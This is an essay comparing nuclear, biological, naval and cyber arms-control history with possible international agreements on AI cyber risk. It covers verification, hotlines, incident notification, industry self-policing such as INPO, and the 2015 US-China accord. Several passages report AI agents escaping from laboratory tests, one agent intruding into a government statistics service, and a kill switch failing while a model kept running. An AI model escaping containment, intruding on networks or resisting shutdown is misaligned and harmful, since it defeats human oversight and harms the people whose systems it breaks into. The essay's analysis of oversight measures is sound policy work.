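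The solution was to inspect less, so the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile factory and designed a sensor for its exit. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that some cheating might be missed. Engineers working on AI verification are applying the same idea by designing equipment that would report only whether a computation broke the rules.

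### Hotlines and warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It used teleprinters because written messages were harder to misunderstand than telephone calls through an interpreter.

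President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson told the Soviets that the American aircraft heading towards it were only going to investigate. The hotline worked because neither side wanted an accidental war and using it revealed no important secrets. Johnson also knew where his aircraft were going and why, but a president might not know this about his or her country's AI agents if they had escaped from a company's test.

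A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with behaviour that could start a fight. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another and use agreed signals, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. It didn't limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail.

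The agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see and film what the other did. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view, which made it easier to admit mistakes. The agreement didn't end deliberate confrontations. In 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to enforce Moscow's view of its territorial waters.

The AI equivalent would be rules on where agents may operate and how laboratories must contain them. But the victim of an AI intrusion, unlike a captain whose ship has been rammed, may not know who was responsible, so private meetings would help only once investigators had identified the source. Admirals could also order their captains to comply, whereas AI companies are privately owned.

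### Inspecting nuclear plants

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and in 1968 governments concluded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology, and IAEA inspectors check that they comply. The treaty also promised negotiations on disarmament.

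Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many governments also relied on American protection. Governments could tolerate the treaty's inspections partly because nuclear technology is separate from most other activity. An inspector at a West German reactor learned little about the country's tanks. West German officials worried in 1967 about theft of industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

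Iraq exposed the main weakness of nuclear inspections, which was that the IAEA had no routine way of looking beyond what a country declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found a large secret programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon, according to Coe and Vaynman. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country gives much fuller information and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test for traces of nuclear material.

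An AI agency that checked only declared data centres could miss a secret project in the same way. But Iraq's later history shows the risk a government can face when inspectors look everywhere. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him.

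Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, which many American officials took as evidence that it was still hiding something. Coe and Vaynman think that without the threat to Saddam's safety, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a strong claim, since the war had several causes. Still, if China refused to let inspectors into a laboratory that also worked for its intelligence service, the refusal wouldn't prove that it was breaking an AI agreement.

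The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took account of this problem by providing for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants while giving inspectors no easy access to military bases. An AI agreement that exempted cyber commands would follow the same pattern.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Richard Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969, and his officials expected little military benefit from such weapons. The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

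The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the programme that the treaty banned. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

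Governments then spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspectors would probably fail to catch cheating and might expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This was the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, and it arose in a field where civilian and military laboratories look much the same.

An unverified promise not to build AI models for attacking other countries would be at least as easy to break, since building a model in secret doesn't require fermenters or a staff of thousands. The convention couldn't reveal what Biopreparat was doing, but it has still done some good. No government now openly claims a right to germ weapons, which makes it easier to condemn one that has them.

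### How AI compares

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Warships at sea | AI cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible hardware | Silos, reactors and enrichment plants | Very little that differs from civilian laboratories | Ships that both sides can watch | Huge data centres for training, but very little for an attack |
| Number of actors | One country in 1945, nine now | Any country with a biotechnology industry, and possibly small groups | Two navies in the 1972 agreement | A few frontier developers, but anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model |
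| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons, companies run many power plants | Companies own much of the legitimate industry | None | Companies own nearly all frontier models |
| Pace of change | Years for a new missile or plant | Slow in 1972, much faster now | Years for a new ship | Months for a new model |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine, but almost none from warheads | Vaccines, medicines and farming | None from mock attacks | Very high, including the repair of software flaws |
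| Demonstrated catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War | Collisions, but no war | None so far, though agents have broken into companies |

In most rows of the table, AI resembles the biological case more than the nuclear one. The main exception is training hardware, which inspectors can count, though this is useful only as long as frontier models need that hardware.

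### Whether the comparison misleads

The most serious objection to learning from nuclear treaties is that nuclear control depends on a scarce material. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but a country can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium, which it can make only in specialised plants. Material in one bomb isn't available for another, whereas a model's parameters can be downloaded and copied any number of times, a problem no nuclear treaty has had to address.

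Nuclear missiles also deter attack while sitting in their silos, so a cap on them does not harm the civilian economy. An AI model is useful only when people run it, so a government that restricts one gives up some of its benefits every day, and the companies that lose sales will complain.

A defender of the comparison can reply that several of the Cold War's successes did not depend on scarce material. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement would have been just as useful if missiles had been easy to copy. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also shows that inspectors can work in a private, dual-use industry. Chemical companies helped shape its procedures, which let them protect trade secrets while proving that they aren't making weapons. The chips needed to train frontier models are also scarce, at least for now.

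This is a convincing answer for warning lines, rules on testing, and perhaps a cap on the largest training runs, but the objection seems right about the hacking skill of models that are already public.

The nuclear record also suggests that a country rarely accepts limits while it is far behind. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed when only the United States had the bomb, and SALT began in 1969, once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles. China is perhaps months behind in AI, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1969 than in 1946. But Beijing may still want to close the gap first, as it does with nuclear weapons. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) points out that adversaries have to be willing to negotiate before anyone can design a way to enforce an agreement.

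### How long agreements took, and what is left

| Agreement | What came before it | Time taken | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Deadlocked within seven months | Never adopted |
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Eight months after the crisis | Sets no limit on arms |
| NPT, 1968 | Cuban missile crisis and China's first test | About three years from the first American draft | In force |
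| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | A missile build-up, with no single crisis | Two and a half years of talks | SALT I expired in 1977, and the US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Naval collisions, especially in 1967 | Four years from the American proposal, but only two rounds of talks | Sets no limit on arms |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | American renunciation, with no single crisis | Just under three years from Britain's draft | In force, without inspections |
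| INF Treaty, 1987 | New missiles in Europe and the war scare of 1983 | Seven years, with a break | Ended in 2019 |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme | Six years | In force for most countries |

Crises often helped produce agreements, but the worst one, Hiroshima, led to the plan that failed. The hotline was the quickest success because it required so little of either side. Even so, it took longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with frontier models in cyber skills.

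New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lapsed on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they were still observing the limits after that. Treaty limits can evidently last a few years without inspections, though each government could still watch the other by satellite, and their forces were large and hard to hide.

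For the first time in more than half a century, the two largest nuclear powers have no binding cap on their arsenals. The NPT still bans new nuclear powers. A 1963 treaty, which China never joined, still bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and a 1967 treaty still bans putting nuclear weapons into orbit. None of these treaties limits how many warheads the United States, Russia or China may own.

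Trump wants any new treaty to include China. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, and American officials say a deal with Russia alone would no longer make sense. China refuses to join because the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

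Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026) notes that the declaration has no deadline, format or commitment to a treaty.

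Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the wording to a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty. But American and Soviet negotiators were already discussing missile limits in Geneva in 1985.

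## What nuclear safety cooperation shows

A reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a missile treaty in Geneva. Five months later both governments signed a convention on warning other countries about nuclear accidents, but they did not sign the missile treaty until December 1987.

Safety is easier to agree on than arms control because governments don't have to give up anything they want to keep. A reactor with better alarms and better-trained operators produces as much electricity as before, and a country that improves its reactors is no weaker against a rival that doesn't. The same is true of rules on how AI laboratories contain their tests. The nuclear record suggests that rivals will join such agreements but resist rules that are expensive or embarrassing.

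### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The Soviet government said nothing about the Chernobyl accident for nearly three days, and Sweden found out by itself. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, reports that the institute learned at about 10 a.m. on Monday 28 April that radiation alarms had gone off at the Forsmark nuclear plant as workers left through the gate. The plant evacuated most of its staff, but its engineers found nothing wrong with the reactors. Soon a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast reported abnormal readings too.

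At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air-sampling stations to check whether other countries were obeying nuclear test bans. Its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident. A weather model run each morning showed that the air had come from the direction of the Baltic republics, Byelorussia and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the scientists had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe write in *Monitoring the fallout* that the scientists first suspected a plant in Lithuania, which was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl was. *Time* reported that Moscow denied everything for six hours before a television newsreader announced the accident in four sentences.

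The *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) made warning other countries a legal duty. If radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State", a government must "forthwith" tell the affected countries and the IAEA what happened, when and where. It must then send what it knows about the cause, the size and makeup of the release, the weather, the readings outside the plant and the protective measures, and keep this information up to date. Every member must have a contact point that is available at all hours.

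Two parts of this duty could be worth copying for AI. It covers accidents at private companies under a government's jurisdiction, so a government can't excuse itself because it doesn't own the reactor. It also covers releases that are only likely and causes that are only assumed, so officials shouldn't wait for a finished investigation. Washington and Beijing have published nothing so specific for their incident channel.

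The convention also has large gaps:

- The government that had the accident decides whether it is significant. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said his country had been slow because officials hadn't understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border, according to Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). He could have given the same excuse if the convention had already been in force.
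- Governments may report smaller accidents but don't have to. The Netherlands wanted to hear about any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, and the conference passed the idea to an IAEA board for later discussion.
- Nuclear weapons are outside the convention. The five countries that then admitted to having them promised separately to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.
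- There is no penalty for staying silent, and a country can opt out of the procedures for settling disputes in court or by arbitration.

A legal duty may still have more effect than advice. The Soviet Union helped write the IAEA's voluntary reporting guidelines of 1984, yet it delayed reporting the Chernobyl accident two years later. Hans Blix, then the agency's head, said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

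In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts reaching the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone, so it could also have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident didn't apply. A government could use the same excuse under an AI agreement that required warnings only after serious harm.

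### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Chernobyl also raised the question of whether countries should have a say in how other governments run their reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, gives them a small say. It came into force in October 1996 and had 77 members by early 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015).

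Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety promise to have a nuclear regulator, to consider safety when choosing sites and designs, and to prepare for emergencies. About every three years each government writes a report on its civilian power plants. The others read it, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. They can't send inspectors or impose penalties, and the preamble says that responsibility for safety rests with the country where the plant is. The review works mainly through embarrassment, though a regulator that wants more money or staff can also use foreign criticism to persuade its own government.

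After a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the convention stricter. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records the amendment, which would have required new plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and avoid lasting contamination of the surrounding area. Owners of existing plants would have had to make appropriate improvements.

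The United States and Russia both worked against the amendment. Their relations were at their worst since the Cold War because of Ukraine, but Swissinfo reported that they shared an interest in avoiding stricter rules, since the United States generated the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that opponents also argued that parliaments would take years to ratify the change. According to the IAEA, the conference's president, Rafael Grossi, feared that the convention's members would split into two groups with different obligations.

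In February 2015 the members unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration instead. It contains principles taken from the Swiss text, and governments are supposed to report at the review meetings on how they apply them. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, called this "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him saying the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

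The obstacle was mainly cost rather than rivalry, since the two countries readily cooperated to oppose the amendment. The United States and China could likewise both promise to contain their tests of hacking agents, then both oppose a rule requiring their laboratories to rebuild the networks used for those tests.

### How American nuclear operators police one another

The companies that run reactors have gone further in cooperating on safety than their governments have. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but noticed the mistake before the core was damaged. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn its other customers, but the company never sent a clear warning. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half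 the core melted.

Later that year the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how bad safety practice had been before the accident and how much INPO did to change it. His title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against all of them.

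An example with invented numbers shows why this belief makes companies police each other. Suppose five companies have one plant each, and a $10 million precaution lowers a plant's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the plant's owner $500 million and the other companies nothing, the precaution saves the owner $5 million on average, which is less than its price. If an accident would cost each company $500 million, the precaution saves the five of them a total of $25 million on average, which is more than its price. But the owner still saves only $5 million, so it probably won't buy the precaution unless the other four insist.

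INPO gave the companies several ways to press each other on safety. Teams that include experienced staff from other plants inspect each site for about two weeks, roughly every two years, and INPO rates the plant. At a private annual meeting, its president has shown the chief executives how their plants compare. A poor rating can also cost money, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The Price-Anderson Act also links the companies financially, as the blogger aashishreddy points out. If an accident costs more than the owner's insurance covers, every other reactor owner in the country has to contribute.

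Peer pressure doesn't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that their managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. A chief executive who ignores INPO therefore risks intervention by the NRC, which can close the plant and cut off its income.

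The institute seems to have made plants safer. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. Both organisations missed serious corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick.

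After Chernobyl, operators extended the idea to the rest of the world. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, before the Cold War ended, and Soviet and Western engineers began visiting each other's plants. This was possible because Soviet and French plants didn't compete for customers, and seeing how a plant trained its operators didn't teach visitors how to build a bomb. But WANO keeps its plant reviews confidential and has no international regulator to enforce its recommendations, and the owner of the Fukushima plant was a member when the 2011 accident happened.

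### Whether one AI accident threatens every laboratory

AI companies have much less reason than nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents. Chernobyl helped persuade Italians to vote against nuclear power in 1987, and Fukushima led Germany to close its reactors. Nothing like this followed the Hugging Face attack. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had confirmed that AI agents had escaped from tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A few weeks later, KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted that the White House did not want to regulate them.

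An AI company can also profit from a rival's accident. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so the accident at Three Mile Island didn't bring neighbouring utilities any new customers. A bank that lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to Anthropic within weeks. If the public turned against American developers as a group, Chinese ones might benefit.

All this could change after a worse accident, such as a long power cut. The utilities founded INPO only after a meltdown, and AI companies may need a similar shock. Legislators could instead give the companies a common interest before an accident by making every frontier developer pay into a fund for the victims of escaped agents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators. Google would then lose money if OpenAI's monitors ignored an alert and an agent escaped and harmed people.

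New companies may be slow to join even when an industry already has a strong safety body. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in an American government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of the nine come from the technology world. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully. These companies haven't seen the benefits of membership, and AI has many more newcomers, including developers of open-weight models in several countries.

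### What self-policing would need

No US federal agency licenses frontier AI laboratories or can close one as the NRC closed Peach Bottom, although European and state laws require some incident reports. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". Lawfare notes that the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government supervision.

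An industry safety body can also weaken a regulator. Nieh has used the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. If AI companies founded a convincing institute of their own, the US government might treat it as a reason not to have a regulator, although INPO's history suggests that the institute would be less effective without one.

Outsiders would also find it harder to detect an AI incident that a laboratory concealed than a concealed nuclear accident. Swedish scientists needed about three hours to work out that a reactor had failed somewhere in the western Soviet Union, because fallout carries evidence of its source. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who. Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI agent's June intrusion into the Medicare statistics service only on 23 September. Cloud companies and victims could pool their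 records of suspicious traffic to help investigators notice when several intrusions came from the same source, but investigators would still need a laboratory's help to learn what its agents had been told to do.

Competition and secrecy make that help harder to get. A utility can describe a stuck valve without giving its neighbour an advantage, but an AI laboratory that describes an escape may reveal how good its unreleased model is or teach criminals a useful technique. INPO and WANO handle the need for secrecy by keeping their reports private. AI companies could do the same, but the public would then have to trust them.

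Competition law is a further problem. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions from competition law while they lobby for new rules. His suspicion is reasonable for agreements to slow down, which could protect the leaders from newcomers. A warning about a hole in a widely used test environment poses much less danger to customers, and a narrow exemption could cover only such warnings.

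### What AI companies accepted in 2026

Several companies have nonetheless agreed to measures that resemble the nuclear ones. On 9 November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security with France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. It also notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text has no means of enforcement.

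The promise to shut systems down needs testing as much as any other promise. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a way to collect reports of AI near misses, comparable to the nuclear near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, he suggested that willing countries and companies start a small pilot by agreeing on categories of incident and what to share about each. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he took the idea from aviation and noted that existing rules may not require anyone to report failures that cause no harm.

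Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). That body answers to a government regulator, but the AI companies want to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The new authority would probably write rules for reporting incidents, support outside tests before release and accredit auditors, according to a Chinese financial news site (李, 2026, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*). Its first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models.

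| Nuclear practice | Nearest AI equivalent in late 2026 | Main weakness of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Governments must report accidents that may affect other countries | Early warnings under the Paris Call | Voluntary, and neither the United States nor China has signed |
| Operators share near misses | Singapore's proposed pilot | Still a proposal |
| INPO inspects plants with staff from other companies | Outside evaluators with "employee-like access" at Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company chooses whom to admit |
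| The NRC can close a plant | The voluntary White House accord | No penalty |

The evaluators come closest to what made INPO work, because they would see a laboratory's daily habits as well as its finished models. They would have to grade every laboratory on the same scale and show the grades to rival chief executives to put similar pressure on managers. Elon Musk has gone further and proposed that competing laboratories test each other's models before release. A rival's engineers would probably be the hardest inspectors to fool, but laboratories want to keep their secrets from rivals most of all.

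## What earlier agreements on cyber operations achieved

Most cyberattacks are deliberate, unlike the accidents that nuclear safety agreements address, and governments order some of the most serious. The United States and China tried to restrain such attacks in an accord of September 2015. It is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI cyber risk because it involved the same two governments, concerned break-ins to computer networks and did not rely on inspectors.

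### The 2015 accord on commercial theft

Chinese hackers had been stealing American companies' trade secrets for years when President Barack Obama raised the matter with Xi Jinping at a summit in California in June 2013. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had just begun leaking documents about America's own spying, so China could call Obama's complaint hypocritical.

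Washington then turned to penalties. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 Obama signed an order letting the government freeze the assets of people and companies behind such theft. By late summer officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese targets, and nine days before his summit with Xi in Washington, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Sanctions would have overshadowed the visit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief.

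The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) records the resulting promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same promise. Washington could therefore hold Beijing to a text that Beijing had published itself, which it can't do with the understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described in November 2026.

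The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline. Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, and they had met three times by the end of 2016. The Trump administration replaced these talks in 2017 with a new forum, which seems to have met only once.

The accord still allowed each government to hack the other, including its defence contractors, for national security. It would have allowed the recent theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials suspected China of carrying out. Washington said it already didn't steal secrets for its companies, so the accord required no change from it. Beijing promised to give up that kind of spying but could continue the rest. Obama was openly unsure that Beijing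 would keep its promise. Standing beside Xi, he renewed the threat of sanctions and asked, "Are words followed by action?" (Associated Press' *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015)).

### Why the intrusions fell

Nine months later FireEye, an American company that investigates break-ins, published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 groups that its analysts believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. The company counted 262 successful intrusions by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks. Active intrusions fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to Segal and Laskai. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years.

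The accord can't have started this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. The charges against the army officers came at about the time the decline began, and so did Xi's own reforms. He was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves. Lawfare suggested that American exposure of the hackers helped him carry out these reforms, which would make the episode closer to cooperation than coercion.

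Some of the theft may have become harder to see. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have moved the work from the army's noisy hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly at its own customers, so a thief who had become more careful would look the same in its figures as one who had stopped.

Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them returned to an American software company it had first broken into in 2012 and looked through files on a navigation project. Navigation software can guide missiles as well as merchant ships, so FireEye couldn't say whether such a theft would break the promise. AI models would raise the same difficulty, because a stolen model could be as useful to an army as to a start-up.

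By late 2018 the US government had concluded that China was no longer complying with the accord. Reuters reported that Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the accord but acknowledged that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the two leaders made it. The same month, the Office of the US Trade Representative announced that China had not fundamentally changed its practices on technology and intellectual property (USTR 2018). Joyce was accusing China of cheating and had no reason to exaggerate the accord's success, so his concession is fair evidence that the accord, or the pressure behind it, reduced attacks for a while.

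Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the theft's return. Beijing may never have meant to stop, only to avoid getting caught. Or it may have decided it had little to gain from complying after the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. If the second explanation is right, a promise about AI would also depend on the rest of the US-China relationship, and new chip controls could lead Beijing to break it.

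### The eleven UN norms

A broader attempt at restraint also dates from 2015. That July the United Nations published a report by experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which set out eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly then called on every member to be guided by them. Three of the norms ask for restraint:

- A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that violate international law.
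- It should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that breaks its legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or stops that infrastructure from serving the public.
- It should not harm another country's official emergency response teams for computer incidents, or use its own teams to attack others.

The other eight describe good practice. States should cooperate on security, consider all the evidence before blaming anyone, help one another pursue criminals and terrorists, and respect human rights online. They should also protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help from a country under attack, protect software supply chains, prevent the spread of malicious tools, and encourage people to report software flaws. An intelligence agency that used an AI model to find flaws would regularly have a reason not to follow the last of these, because it could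 no longer use a flaw once it had reported it.

The norms are voluntary, as the UN's most recent working group on the subject repeated in its final report of July 2025, according to IISD. Their first serious test came about five months after a Russian expert joined the consensus on the text, when Ukraine suffered a blackout that American prosecutors blamed on Russian officers.

### Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and American operations

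In February 2024 agencies from the United States and its closest allies warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into companies that run American communications, energy, transport and water systems. It had been inside some of them for at least five years, mostly using the victims' own administrative tools, which made it hard to detect. It stole little of obvious intelligence value, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied responsibility. The Wall Street Journal later reported that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials made remarks that the Americans took as an indirect admission, linked to American support for Taiwan.

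Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials tie to the Chinese state, hacked telephone companies. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. The hackers collected call records, listened to some calls by people in politics and gained access to systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI later said the campaign extended to about 80 countries.

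Read literally, the norm on infrastructure may permit both campaigns. Salt Typhoon spied on telephone networks without disrupting them. Volt Typhoon acquired the means to cause damage but, as far as is publicly known, didn't use it. Because the norm concerns harm, a state can spend years preparing to black out a city and violate the norm only when it causes the blackout, by which point a voluntary norm will matter little.

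The United States has acted similarly. The New York Times reported in 2019 that it had placed malicious code in Russia's electricity grid, though Trump denied it. In a 2018 military strategy quoted by Segal and Laskai, the United States said it would "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", which means working inside foreign networks in peacetime. In October 2025 China accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, on which banks and power grids depend. When American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, much of Caracas lost power. Trump attributed the blackout to American expertise but did not say whether that meant hacking.

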